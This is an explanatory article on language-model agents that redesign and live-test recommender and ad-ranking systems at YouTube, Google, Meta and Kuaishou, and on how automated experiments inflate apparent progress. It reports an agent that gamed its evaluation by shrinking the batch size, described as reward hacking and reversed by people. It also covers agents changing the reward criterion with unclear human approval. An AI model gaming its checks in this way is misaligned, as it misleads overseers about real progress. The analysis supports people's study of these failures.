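Overall, the priorities of the reward models, which learn from human choices to score answers, were closest to people's. Meta's practice of training on reviewers' past decisions may therefore preserve human priorities better than giving a general-purpose model a copy of the rules. However, when the researchers used reward models to train two chatbots, the chatbots' priorities moved no closer to people's.

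### The threshold for action

A label takes effect only when its score crosses a threshold, which people usually choose. According to the Reuters documents, Meta banned advertisers only if its automated systems predicted they were at least 95% certain to be committing fraud. Likely scammers below that threshold could keep advertising but had to pay more to win an auction, under a system called "penalty bids". The documents don't identify the automated systems as language models, but the threshold would work the same way for any model that produces a score.

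Fortune (2025) repeats the 95% figure but takes it from Reuters, so the article is not independent confirmation. Meta spokesman Andy Stone told Reuters that the documents "present a selective view". In the replies Reuters quotes, he disputes an estimate of Meta's revenue from scams and several other points, but not the threshold.

To illustrate the effect of such a threshold, suppose a platform has 100,000 advertisers, of whom 5,630 are scammers, and a model estimates the probability that each advertiser is a scammer.

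| Ban at or above | Scammers banned | Honest advertisers banned | Scammers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 980 | 20 | 4,650 |
| 80% | 2,740 | 260 | 2,890 |
| 50% | 4,690 | 1,310 | 940 |

Lowering the threshold from 95% to 80% catches 1,760 more scammers and bans 240 more honest businesses, or about seven scammers for each honest business. Lowering it again to 50% catches fewer than two more scammers for each additional honest business banned. A better model would improve the results at every threshold, but someone would still have to choose which threshold to use.

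The choice depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *H* be the harm from leaving a scammer in place and *C* the harm from banning an honest advertiser. If an advertiser has probability *p* of being a scammer, doing nothing costs *pH* on average and a ban costs (1 − *p*)*C*. A ban is better when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

A threshold of 95% is right if banning an honest advertiser is 19 times as bad as leaving a scammer in place. A threshold of 80% is right if it is 4 times as bad, and 50% is right if the two mistakes are equally bad.

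A ratio of 19 is hard to defend for scams. A wrongful ban can badly damage a small business, but the business can appeal, while scam victims may never recover their money. The pipeline also makes a missed scammer more harmful. According to the documents, users who click on a scam advertisement are likely to see more of them because Meta's system personalises advertisements by interest. Penalty bids count in Meta's favour because they reduce the harm that a scammer below the threshold can do. Stone said that tests after Meta introduced them showed fewer reports of scams and slightly lower advertising revenue.

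Revenue also seems to have been a factor. According to a February 2025 document, the team vetting advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million over six months. The manager in charge called this a revenue guardrail. It works like a guardrail metric in an A/B test, here limiting how much revenue Meta could lose to a measure meant to protect users. Stone said the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

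Thresholds can also differ between customers. A small advertiser had to be flagged for promoting financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, according to one document, while some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes without being blocked. A more accurate language model would make each flag more reliable, but it would not change how many flags an account can collect before Meta blocks it.

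The formula works only if the scores are accurate probabilities. If only 85 of every 100 advertisers that a model scores at 95% are scammers, the company is banning more honest advertisers than it thinks. Two models may also score the same post differently, so a company that replaces its model but keeps the same threshold may remove more or fewer posts. The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and then told staff to switch to its own Muse Spark. After such a switch, someone has to check the new model's scores against known cases and set the threshold again.

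### When users say what they want

Facebook's "Your Algorithm", launched on 13 October 2026, lets people describe in their own words what they want to see more or less of. Instagram introduced a version for Reels, its short videos, in December 2025. *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Meta may ask follow-up questions, and that the company says recommendations "respond in real time, adapting within the same session". A language model has to turn a request such as "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" into a form the pipeline can use, which includes deciding whether the local newspaper's report on a flood counts as a disaster video.

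Such controls could correct a weakness of engagement ranking. *CTRL-Rec* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for content that helps her learn about other perspectives, which she may want on reflection even though her clicks have never shown it. There is also evidence that people predict their own ratings better than recommender systems do (*You Know What You Will Like*, 2026). The Twitter study described earlier ranked posts by stated preference, but only posts that participants had already rated. A language model could extend this kind of ranking to a live feed by applying a written request to new posts.

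Recommendation systems can use text that people wrote for purposes other than changing their feed. Meta (2025) announced that from 16 December it would use people's interactions with its AI features to personalise posts and advertisements. Someone who asks the chatbot about baby names for a character in a novel might then see advertisements for prams.

*CLEAR* (2026) describes a design that treats inferred and declared interests differently. When the system infers an interest and puts it into words, it searches the user's history for activity that supports the phrase, and discards the phrase if it finds too little. If the same activity supports two phrases, the system can treat them as duplicates. A declared interest needs no such support, since it may be too new to appear in the user's activity, but it must still pass the platform's policy checks. This distinction seems sensible because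 a user's own statement is already evidence of the interest.

Deciding what to do is harder when a user's behaviour later contradicts the request. Suppose a user asks for fewer disaster videos and then watches three to the end because there is a flood near her parents' house. If her request subtracts 0.3 from the score of such videos and each one she finishes adds 0.1, the request has no effect after the third. She would probably conclude that the control doesn't work. Meta says it combines people's instructions with existing signals (Trattner, 2026, *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*), so something similar could happen on Facebook.

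There are reasons not to always favor a user's request over their viewing behavior. People ask for documentaries and then watch pranks, and they might not open a feed that followed every such request literally. Requests also go out of date, and the language model may have misunderstood them. But finishing a video is ambiguous evidence. Trattner notes that someone may do so out of enjoyment or fear, or to check whether it is true, and watch time alone can't reliably distinguish these motives.

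Trattner proposes separating requests by how firm they are. If a user removes a topic or pauses it for a month, the instruction should hold for the stated period whatever the user watches, unless the user deliberately changes it. A softer request to show less of something can adapt to behaviour, provided the interface makes this clear. This is persuasive, mainly because users can cancel a firm instruction they regret, but may not notice when the system stops following one or know why the topic has come back.

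Even a firm instruction depends on the model's labels. A ban on disaster videos, for example, won't catch a flood video labeled "local news". Trattner therefore wants the interface to explain how it has interpreted a request and let the user correct that interpretation. Trattner also proposes testing controls over time, by checking whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" reduces a topic's frequency compared with a suitable baseline. None of this helps people who never open the settings, because they still get the default ranking and thresholds.

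## Agents that redesign the recommender

People who never open the settings get the ranking the company's engineers chose. To change that ranking, an engineer forms a hypothesis, edits the code, trains a new model, checks it against past data, runs an A/B test and takes the result to launch review. In *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking*, Gao, Sunkara and colleagues (2026) estimate that the steps before the A/B test take a senior engineer days to weeks for one of Meta's advertising models. Most models therefore get little attention, and an idea that works on one may never be tried on the others.

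In 2026, Google, Meta and Kuaishou all described agents that carry out much of the procedure for changing a recommender. Some of these agents also change the criterion for a good recommendation.

### YouTube's two agents

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at YouTube that writes changes to the site's ranking models and tests them on live viewers. It runs mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model. Its designers treat the engineer's job as two nested optimization problems.

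The lower problem is ordinary training. Given a configuration Φ, training finds the model parameters θ that minimize a loss L on the logged data D:

θ\*(Φ) = the θ that minimizes L(D; θ, Φ)

The configuration covers choices that engineers normally make. It includes the optimizer (the method that adjusts the parameters during training), the architecture of the network, and the reward function, which is the formula that tells the model in training which outcomes count as good. The upper problem is to find the configuration whose trained model does best on the north-star metrics M, while keeping costs G, such as the cost of training, below a limit C:

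Φ\* = the Φ that maximizes M(θ\*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

A computer can solve the lower problem in hours, but it can't solve the upper one from past data because M depends on how people respond to the new model over days or weeks. YouTube's researchers used to search for better configurations by trial and error, and the agents now do this.

The **offline agent** starts a new run each day and wakes every five minutes to suggest changes, schedule training jobs or score finished models. Its prompt contains the current configuration, the offline metric to minimize, the live metrics in order of importance and the results of past experiments. For each proposal it returns a short explanation and the change itself, usually about ten lines in a model definition of about a thousand.

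Wang and colleagues split this agent into three "personas", versions of the prompt with different tools, to handle the optimizer, the architecture and the reward separately. A single agent with access to the whole codebase had started to make things up once its input reached about 400,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The developers also had to ask explicitly for a mix of exploration, exploitation and innovation, because otherwise the agent mostly made tiny adjustments, such as trying a learning rate of 0.11 after 0.1.

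Once a day, the **online agent** ranks the candidates and lists the best few to test on viewers. It trains any newcomers to the list and assigns them live traffic. Candidates already in a test lose their traffic if they drop off the list. The software therefore decides which viewers' feeds become experiments, and for how long. Its guardrails are instructions in the prompt, such as keeping a certain metric from rising by more than 1%. Wang and colleagues don't mention any separate software that would stop a test if the language model failed to follow such an instruction.

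Both agents rely on an **experiment journal**, a shared record of every configuration tried, its offline score and any live results. If a kind of change has often looked good offline and then failed with viewers, the offline agent can avoid it. In a trial on the optimizer, removing the agent's history made its results much worse, by about as much as switching to a smaller language model did. Wang and colleagues also call it "critical" to tell the agent that it is an expert engineer, but their evidence is weak because the results of six runs with that line and six without it overlap widely.

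Two steps remain for engineers, who give the offline agent an initial research idea and review the metrics that the online agent has collected.

### Changing what counts as success

When the optimizer persona replaces one training method with another, the goal of training stays the same, so a drop in loss from 0.50 to 0.48 means the new model is better at predicting the same thing.

A new reward function changes what the model predicts, so its loss cannot be compared with the loss under the old one. Wang and colleagues give the example of a reward based only on clicks, which will have a lower loss than one based on clicks and satisfaction because clicks are easier to predict. An agent that picked rewards by their loss would favour whatever is easiest to predict, whether or not it benefits anyone.

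The reward persona queries the user logs for patterns, such as whether videos that people share also get more watch time. It writes a new reward formula based on what it finds, trains a model on it, and scores the model by how well its predictions match behaviour that the company considers desirable, such as long watches. This avoids the problem with the loss, but the score is itself biased, because a reward that favours long watches will tend to do well on a test of long watches.

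YouTube's old reward had the form (A + B) × C, with the names of the signals withheld. The agent multiplied this by a new factor that reflects whether the user is "actively engaging with content on the site". The published code fragment subtracts something from 1 and appears to set a minimum value, so the factor probably lowers the reward when the user is inactive.

Suppose a woman plays rain sounds all night and watches a bread-baking lesson, pausing and rewinding it. In this invented example, the old reward gives the rain 8 points and the lesson 5. If the new factor is 0.5 for the rain and 1 for the lesson, the scores become 4 and 5. A model trained on the new scores will learn to favour lessons over rain for viewers like her. This could easily be an improvement, but it depends on a judgement that background sound is worth less than active viewing, and someone who needs the rain to fall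 asleep might disagree.

People still choose the north-star metrics that the reward is meant to serve and rank them by importance, and a reward that damages those metrics should fail its live test. This limits the agent, but the metrics are averages over many viewers, and different rewards can produce similar averages with quite different feeds. A formula could pass if it slightly pleased most people but took sleep sounds away from a few. The agent has discretion among all the formulas that pass, and Wang and colleagues themselves write that it can "redefine the business logic of success".

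Changing the numbers inside an existing reward can also change which video wins, as with the weights for the prank and the bread lesson. The same system tuned four such numbers. In two weeks it found values that improved both metrics YouTube was tracking, after engineers had tried and failed for several months. The agent had no offline score for this task and searched entirely through live tests, so viewers also got the settings that turned out worse.

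### What YouTube gained

Wang and colleagues report nine changes on two YouTube surfaces (pages or feeds that show recommendations). They give each change's effect on a YouTube-wide metric and a metric for the surface, but don't name either metric. The new reward raised the YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% (95% interval 0.02% to 0.08%) and the surface metric by 0.17% (0.13% to 0.22%). Tuning the reward's four numbers added 0.05% (0.01% to 0.08%) and 0.21% (0.13% to 0.29%), respectively. The largest gain came from a new architecture on the second surface, which raised the YouTube-wide metric by 0.08% (0.04% to 0.13%) and the surface metric by 1.10% (0.98% to 1.22%).

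These effects are small, but so are the effects of most changes engineers make. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the engineers' launches on the first surface over the previous six months when measured by the YouTube-wide metric, and 73% when measured by the surface metric. Two of the nine changes were meant to speed up training, and together they made it eight times faster.

Six of the nine clearly raised the YouTube-wide metric. One of the other three, a refinement of the architecture, raised the surface metric by 0.12% (0.05% to 0.19%), while the YouTube-wide metric changed by −0.02% (−0.05% to 0.01%). One possible explanation is that the surface drew viewers away from other parts of YouTube.

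The difference in speed is much larger. Wang and colleagues estimate that engineers run roughly 1 to 10 experiments a week and the agents around 100. They also estimate that an experiment used to take 1 to 10 hours of an engineer's time and now takes none, although this can't include the initial idea and the final review. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months. Training and testing each model takes as much computing power as before, so running ten times as many experiments takes about ten times the computing power.

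### A new loss in two days

*RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026), from another Google team, describes a system of agents that tries to improve a retrieval model. One agent proposes an idea, a second criticises it, a third writes the code, and a fourth coordinates the work. The system keeps a change if the main offline metric rises by more than a set margin and the secondary metrics stay above their thresholds. Otherwise it restores the previous version. It ran five experiments at a time and completed 41 in about two days.

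The main metric was NDCG, which is higher when the items a person chose appear nearer the top of the list. It rose 19.9%, from 0.4796 to 0.5751. Pan and colleagues attribute the largest gain, 10.7%, to the eighteenth idea, which was to weight training examples by watch time.

The model learns to match each user with the items they chose rather than with other items in the same batch. Without weights, a video that someone watched for 100 seconds counts as much as one they watched for 900. The system first tried weighting each example by a logarithm of watch time, and a simple logarithm would make the longer watch count about one and a half times as much. It then switched to the square root, which makes it count three times as much, and NDCG rose again.

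Pan and colleagues present this as part of an "architectural" improvement, but it also changes the training criterion to favour long watches more strongly. A forty-second video that fully answers someone's question now counts for less in training, and if retrieval drops it, no later model can bring it back. An engineer asked to approve a better architecture might not realise that the approval also covered the new criterion.

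In a live test, the best model raised "user satisfaction" by 3.77% and "unique content" by 7.44%, and cut discovery time for new items by 16.5%. The last two figures are some evidence that the new loss didn't narrow what people saw. But Pan and colleagues don't define satisfaction or report confidence intervals or the length of the test, so the 3.77% is hard to compare with YouTube's much smaller gains.

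After the fortieth idea, the system mostly made small adjustments that failed, and in longer sessions it sometimes repeated failed experiments. In a separate session, it raised its score by making the test easier, and people had to notice and reverse the change. Pan and colleagues describe the humans as "strategic observers and high-level innovators", but don't say who started the live test or whether the model went to all users.

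### Meta's checkpoints

Meta introduced its Ranking Engineer Agent in March 2026 to work on the models that rank advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. The agent proposes hypotheses from a database of past experiments and from published research, and tests them separately. It then combines the promising ones and uses the rest of its budget on the best candidates. It shuts down while a model trains and resumes when the job finishes, so one project can run for weeks. An engineer must approve the plan and the estimated computing cost before the agent starts.

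Meta says that three engineers using the agent produced launch proposals for eight models, work that used to need two engineers per model. By that count, three engineers did the work of sixteen, which is roughly the fivefold gain in output that the company reports. Meta also says the agent "doubled average model accuracy over baseline" on six models. That claim is harder to interpret, because mature advertising models are unlikely to have become twice as accurate. The company may mean that the improvements were twice as large as usual.

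The A-MLE paper by Gao and colleagues, many of whom also worked on the Ranking Engineer Agent, describes human involvement in more detail. An engineer approves the agent's hypothesis or substitutes another, then confirms the set of experiments and the computing budget. After the experiments, the engineer checks the results and the statistics before the agent writes a proposal. The engineer then revises the proposal and sends it to Meta's standard review. The engineer can end the session at any of these points. As described, this is the most closely supervised of the large companies' systems.

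In offline tests on one experimental model, the agent's best configuration reduced prediction error by 2.56%, compared with 0.44% for an earlier version of the system that explored a single hypothesis. Gao and colleagues say that reviewers accepted the agent's proposals at a "much higher rate" than those from the previous workflow, but give no figures. They report no live tests, so it isn't clear how the better predictions affected advertisers or the people who saw the advertisements.

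They also compared language models while keeping the rest of the system fixed. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 explored most aggressively, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models were more conservative. Under a stressful, competitive prompt, Sonnet 4.0 found the largest improvement of any configuration, while GPT-5 became more cautious and lost most of its gains. The risk a company takes with its ranking models can therefore depend on its choice of language model and the wording of the prompt, which few people would think of as decisions about risk.

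In November, Meta said that agents had cut the median computing cost of training fourfold for selected combinations of advertising models and techniques, according to EconoTimes' *Meta says AI agents cut training costs for some ad models* (2026). Meta also said that engineers could handle three times as many model adaptations.

### Kuaishou's 374 ideas

Unlike Meta's agents, Kuaishou's AgentX also runs live tests. One agent proposes ideas, a second writes and checks the code, and a third assigns traffic and evaluates the results. A fourth stage revises the agents' instructions.

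In three weeks, three copies of the system produced 374 ideas for the app's main feed and its local-services business. Of these, 106 passed validation, 100 reached a live test and 10 qualified for full launch. *AgentX* reports that the eight successful changes to the main feed added a "cumulative" 0.561% to the time people spent in the app. That is about 20 seconds a day per person, assuming an hour of daily use, as earlier for Kuaishou. If the developers got this figure by adding up the results of separate tests, the changes' combined effect may be smaller.

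A human engineer's ideas were about twice as likely to reach launch as AgentX's, at 5.1% compared with 2.7%. AgentX made up for this by running more experiments. Each copy ran about 12 at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, and produced 3.7 times as much extra app time per week. The 90 experiments that did not qualify were also run on real users. The comparison gives no figure for the time people spent reviewing AgentX's ideas.

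Validation combines automated checks with a point at which a person can approve, revise, defer or reject an idea. The pass rate was 28%. Nearly two thirds of the rejected ideas failed because another experiment was already using the setting they needed to change. Only 1.2%, or about three of 268, failed because the hypothesis was weak or the idea put a guardrail at risk. The true number of weak ideas is probably higher, since the developers counted only one reason per idea and gave priority to conflicts over settings. Even so, the pass rate is a poor measure of how carefully anyone judged the ideas' merits.

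One case shows how the system changes a ranking formula. Its task was to increase watch time without reducing the number of videos shown. It proposed a bonus for videos that people tend to share, save or replay:

score = *R* × (1 + *βP*)

Here *R* is a base score that emphasises relevance, *P* is the predicted value of those later actions, and *β* sets the size of the bonus. In the live test, per-capita watch time rose by only 0.034% and a separate measure, "user watch time", by 0.021%. The number of active devices, usage among people aged 18 to 30 and several measures of variety fell slightly. The agent concluded that the bonus was also rewarding bait, and tried a second formula:

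score = *D* × (1 + *β*(*u*) × max(*P* − *τ*, 0))

A video now gets a bonus only if *P* exceeds a threshold *τ*, and the size of the bonus depends on how active the user is. The base score *D* emphasises viewing time. This version raised watch time by 0.071%.

The developers attribute the gain to the bonus becoming more reliable once the system filtered it for quality. They may be right, but the second formula made three changes at once, one of which replaced relevance with viewing time as the base of the score. Since the goal was more watch time, this change could account for much of the gain. The developers say that the guardrails for user experience stayed stable in the second test, but they don't say whether the small declines in variety and among young adults went away.

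The third agent ends each test with a verdict of keep, extend or discard. Its guardrails are looser than the fixed margins described earlier. AgentX combines several business goals into one score. Severe damage blocks a change, but moderate damage sends it to human reviewers, who can approve it if the gain is large enough. The developers argue that strict limits on many noisy metrics would reject good changes by chance. This is a fair point, but the looser guardrails also mean that a gain to the business can outweigh harm to users.

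The last stage of AgentX rewrites the instructions of one agent at a time. It runs the old and new instructions on the same tasks, has a language model score the outputs, and keeps the new version if it scores higher and passes a safety check. Over five rounds, the score of the agent that proposes ideas rose from 75% to 98%. The early edits made that agent restate its constraints and list its evidence, which should help reviewers. Because the scores came from a language model, the increase doesn't show that the ideas were better for viewers.

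### Who decides

Agents do similar work in the systems up to the end of offline testing. The systems differ more in what happens after that, which is also the stage their developers disclose least about.

| System | Proposes changes | Writes code | Tests offline | Starts live tests | Approves full launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Agent, from an engineer's initial idea | Agent | Agent | Agent | Engineers review metrics; approver not stated |
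| RecEvolve (Google) | Agent; engineers can add ideas | Agent | Agent | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ranking Engineer Agent (Meta) | Agent; engineer approves plan and budget | Agent | Agent | Not stated | People give "final approvals"; no details |
| A-MLE (Meta) | Agent; engineer approves or replaces idea | Agent | Agent; engineer confirms results | Not stated | Standard review; approver not stated |
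| AgentX (Kuaishou) | Agent; people review shortlisted ideas | Agent | Agent | Agent | Launch review; approver not stated |

The gaps in the last column may only mean that the developers thought launch review was too routine to describe, but launch review is the decision that affects the most people. At YouTube, for example, an engineer who "reviews experiment metrics" might be free to reject a new reward because of what it rewards, or might only check that the metrics went up.

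Companies can let agents do much of the engineering and still decide what counts as an improvement. *MLE Agents* (Raj, 2026) describes agents that work on large search rankers while engineers set the objective, direct the agents' search and review the final model. In one campaign, the agents completed 1,097 experiments, and the best model increased the number of searches by 0.23% in a live test. Although engineers controlled the objective, several of the improvements were architectures that the team had never tried. The agents in *AutoLR* (2026) stop after offline evaluation, and engineers choose which candidates to test on users.

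Some evidence also suggests that language models are better at writing a change than at deciding what kind of change to try. In *RecHarness* (Ling, Li and colleagues, 2026), people set the objective, the validation metric and a list of permitted directions, such as architecture or regularization. A simple statistical method then chose a direction based on past success, and a language model wrote the code. On public data, the resulting models placed the right item in the top ten 63.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% when the language model chose the direction. People keep control of the criterion the recommender is optimized for only if they leave it off the list, and the paper's examples of directions include the design of the loss.

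Other companies are likely to adopt such systems because the reported gains are consistent and the language models are cheap. *Cost-Aware Agentic Feature Optimization System for Fleet-Scale Ranking Models* (Gligorijevic, 2026) reports a 0.20% gain in a "primary online metric" from agents that choose the inputs for many ranking models at once.

In every case the developers report their own results, on metrics their companies chose. A randomized live test is good evidence that a change moved a metric, but Google's teams don't define the metrics behind their main results. The other developers mostly measure time spent, searches, revenue or the accuracy of advertising predictions. Kuaishou counts 20 extra seconds the same whether the viewer enjoyed them or later regretted them.

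## How automated experiments produce false progress

A recommender's recorded score can rise without the recommender getting any better. Engineers have always had this problem, but agents run far more experiments, so they are more likely to accept a mistaken result. They also build each new version on the last one they accepted, which makes mistakes harder to remove.

### A smaller batch and a higher score

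In one session, RecEvolve, Google's system of agents for improving a retrieval model, cut the training batch from about 8,000 examples to 1,000, and the model's scores went up. The other items in a batch serve as wrong answers, so in a smaller batch the right item is compared with fewer of them and ranks higher even if the model has learned nothing.

The main metrics covered only the top 50 places. A random guess puts the right item there about 0.6% of the time among 8,000 candidates (50/8,000) and 5% of the time among 1,000. A smaller candidate set also raises a good model's score. A model that ranks the right item above 99% of the others puts it in about 81st place out of 8,000, but 11th out of 1,000. For a user with one right item, NDCG over the top 50 is 1/log₂(1 + rank), or zero if the item ranks below 50th. The same model would therefore score 0 with 8,000 candidates and 0.28 with 1,000.

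RecEvolve rejects a change if its secondary metrics fall below their thresholds, but that rule was unlikely to catch this exploit. The secondary metrics also depend on where the right item ranks among the same candidates, so they would have risen too. People eventually noticed the exploit and restored the earlier version. Pan and colleagues call it reward hacking but don't explain how people noticed it.

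The usual defence is to prevent the agent from changing the test. *AutoLR* describes an automatic check that sends back any proposal that would alter the evaluation code. This check alone would not have protected RecEvolve, because batch size is an ordinary training setting that also happened to change the test. The developers would also have had to keep the number of wrong answers in the test constant.

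In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) deliberately induced a different kind of exploit. They gave agents the validation data, the examples used to compare models, and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on data the agents had never seen. To detect exploits, the researchers summarised each strategy in a few words, gave the summary to a fresh agent without the validation data, and checked whether it reproduced the gain. This method caught every exploit and wrongly flagged 9% of genuine results. It would probably miss the batch-size trick, because a summary as short as "use a batch of 1,000" would let a fresh agent get the same inflated score.

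### Luck that becomes the baseline

Training the same model twice usually gives slightly different scores, partly because training starts from random values. A useless change can therefore look like an improvement, and some systems then keep it permanently.

AutoLR, which the Chinese company NetEase uses to improve the feeds in its gaming-community app, combines click and watch-time metrics into one offline score, *s*. For each proposed change it calculates

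Δ = *s*(changed version) − *s*(baseline)

If Δ reaches a threshold and the guardrail metrics stay acceptable, the system marks the change KEEP and uses the changed version as the baseline for later experiments. It can do this after a single training run. If the gain is somewhat smaller, the system marks the change PACK and saves it without changing the baseline. It discards all other changes.

The developers call the resulting risk a "KEEP ratchet". A lucky result raises the recorded score, and later changes build on it. Because the recorded score never falls, it looks like progress whether or not the model is improving.

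They audited several months of logs and found 1,586 completed evaluations, of which 1,583 had a usable score change.

| | Single- and two-column feed | Immersive-video feed |
|---|---|---|
| Usable score changes | 810 | 773 |
| Width of the middle half of changes | 0.00126 | 0.00120 |
| Changes reaching +0.001 | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Marked KEEP | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| Marked PACK | 12.6% | 7.4% |

The auditors applied 0.001 afterwards as a reference value, because the logs record the threshold's origin for only 480 evaluations. AutoLR had an option to raise the threshold in line with the noise in repeat runs, but it was switched off, and the archive contained no usable measurements of that noise.

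If the spread of score changes came entirely from normally distributed noise, that noise would have a standard deviation of about 0.0009, almost as large as the reference threshold. The real noise is probably smaller, because some changes must have been better than others. The audit could not separate noise from real differences, so it could not establish how many of the roughly 70 KEEPs were false or how much of the recorded progress was real. The logs also do not reliably link offline candidates to the versions engineers later tested on users. Nine of those versions showed gains in live tests, which suggests at least some of the progress was real.

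To see how the ratchet can produce false gains, suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect. Luck moves each measured score up or down with a standard deviation equal to the threshold, but a fresh measurement of the baseline always gives its true score. About 16% of a bell curve lies more than one standard deviation above the middle, so the agent keeps about 16 of the changes. Each appears to gain 1.5 thresholds on average, for a total of 24 thresholds, when the true gain is zero. Anyone who checked the fresh baseline scores would see that they had not changed.

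If the system instead stores the winning change's inflated score as the score to beat, false gains accumulate more slowly. After the first one, the stored score is too high by about 1.5 times the threshold. The next useless change then has to score at least 2.5 standard deviations above its true value by chance, which happens about 0.6% of the time. The system would keep only one or two of the 100 changes, but it would also block real improvements. A change that truly improves the score by twice the threshold has an 84% chance of passing against a fresh baseline, but only a 31% chance against the inflated score.

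As published, RecEvolve stores the winning version's score and requires later versions to beat it by a small margin. RecHarness, by Ling and colleagues, accepts an ordinary edit if it raises the score by any amount. Under the same assumptions, with the starting score equally noisy, about four of 100 useless changes tried one after another would set a new record. But Ling and colleagues kept their test data out of the search and used it only once, at the end, so the final results on public data don't depend on those records.

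*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that build machine-learning models, reports an extreme case. Bugs in the evaluation code sometimes produced a perfect score, and after that no real improvement could score higher.

### Why the winners disappoint

The best of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one, so its measured gain is usually too large. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. For example, the best of seven useless changes will on average look 1.35 standard deviations better than it is.

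*MLE Agents*, by Li, Liang and Raj, describes Meta's agents for search ranking. In each round, the agents train about seven candidates alongside an unchanged copy of the current model, which serves as a baseline. A candidate must beat the copy by 0.0005 on a measure of prediction error. The developers set this margin at the average difference between repeat runs of the same model.

A useless change would still pass this test about 21% of the time if the differences follow a bell curve. If all 1,097 candidates had been useless, about 230 would have passed, compared with the 325 that did. Many candidates probably made the model worse, in which case luck explains fewer of the 325. But all the candidates in a round are compared with the same copy, so if that copy happens to score badly, they all look better.

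Some of the accepted changes did little to improve the final model. Its ten largest changes appeared to reduce the error by 0.0227 in total, but the whole model's improvement was 0.0224. The other changes therefore added nothing on balance, and Li and colleagues confirm that some made the score worse. The agent needed 18 further experiments before it removed one harmful change. The campaign made real progress, because the model improved a live metric, but the number of accepted changes is a poor measure of that progress.

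Live tests also exaggerate the gains from the changes they select. According to *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026), this bias grows with the noise and the selection threshold, and shrinks as the true effect gets larger. Recommender changes usually have tiny effects, so they are highly susceptible to it. Suppose a change truly adds 0.05% to viewing time, the test has a standard error of 0.05%, and the company launches only changes that appear to add at least 0.1%. The changes that pass will appear to add 0.126% on average, two and a half times the true effect. Eight such launches would appear to add about 1% in total but actually add 0.4%.

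*MUSE* (2025) cites Lee and Shen's 2018 work on adding up the effects of significant experiments. The gains from AutoLR's nine launches add up to a 10.83% increase in time spent on content, a total its developers present only as descriptive. The true combined effect is probably smaller.

How much the winner's curse matters depends on the decision. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes several definitions of the curse, including the difference between the chosen version's estimated and true effects. A company forecasting revenue needs to know that difference, but one that is only choosing between two versions may choose correctly even if it overestimates the gain.

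### Using the same test again and again

An agent can also produce false progress when it proposes changes in response to earlier scores and then tests them on the same data. The changes may come to fit quirks of that data, even if each comparison would have been sound on its own.

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, measured the combined effect of reusing test data, testing repeatedly and picking winners. In each of 30 runs, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round, for 200 rounds, to a program that classifies forest land. When the system accepted whichever change scored highest on a test set of 2,000 examples, 75 of about 390 accepted changes, or 19%, brought no improvement on a large set of unseen data. With a test set five times as large, 71 accepted changes still brought no improvement.

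The final programs still gained 7.04 percentage points in accuracy on the unseen data, and the gain measured on the test set was only 0.43 points higher. False acceptances had slowed or confused the search but had not prevented real progress.

Other evidence suggests that agents overfit less than theory allows. Across eight datasets, Bertran and colleagues found that a fresh agent could largely reproduce an ordinary search's results from a 32-token description, and a message that short can't carry many quirks of the test data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that choosing the final model on data used in the search worked almost as well as choosing it on fresh data. They attribute the decline earlier researchers saw in long searches to inconsistent, noisy evaluation.

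Recommenders have very large test sets, so training noise and badly designed tests are probably bigger dangers than memorised data. More test data doesn't remove training noise. A lucky training run may produce a model that is slightly better, but when the company retrains it on new data, the gain is lost and the useless code change stays.

### Quick gains and hidden trade-offs

Agents can also find real gains that don't last. When RecEvolve had few training steps for each experiment, it consistently favoured very high learning rates, up to 3.0. The learning rate sets how far each step adjusts the model. A high rate can improve the model quickly at first but then prevent it from settling on a good solution.

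An agent that compares versions only on short runs can reject the better one. If one version scores 0.50 after a short run and 0.52 after a full one, while another scores 0.47 and then 0.55, the agent will choose the first. Pan and colleagues checked promising results from short runs against full runs of two million steps. This is a good safeguard, but a version that improves slowly never gets a full run because its short-run score is too low.

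Live tests have a similar bias. Meta's test ran for just over a week, and Ling and colleagues' test ran for seven days. A feed that shows more bait might increase viewing in the first week but drive people away over three months, and neither test ran long enough to detect that loss.

Pan and colleagues report that a change that improves every offline metric can still produce a trade-off online. Offline metrics mostly measure how well a model predicts past behaviour, and a better model can predict clicks, shares and long watches more accurately all at once. But these aims compete when the system chooses what to show. The model may better predict both that a viewer would finish a prank video and that they would value a bread-making lesson, but the system can play only one of them first.

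The first version of Meta's search agents optimized a metric based on clicks. The metric rewarded the model for predicting obvious outcomes, such as clicks by people who were already looking for a particular result, and gains in the metric did not reliably benefit users. Engineers then created a new offline score that gave 70% of the weight to actions after the click.

The new offline score still did not measure speed, so slower results did not lower it. In the live test, results took longer to appear on screen. The actions after the click, which made up most of the score, changed in the intended direction, but Li and colleagues do not report a significant gain in them. Even the 0.23% rise in searches (95% interval 0.08% to 0.38%) is ambiguous, since people may search more because the suggestions are useful or because the first search failed.

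Some offline gains may never affect what anyone sees. The largest single gain that Li and colleagues list came from reducing label smoothing, a setting that limits overconfident predictions by training the model towards, say, 2% instead of 0% for things people didn't do. This raises all the low probabilities a little. Reducing it makes the probabilities more accurate, which improves the score, but may leave the suggestions in the same order.

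### What better tests cost

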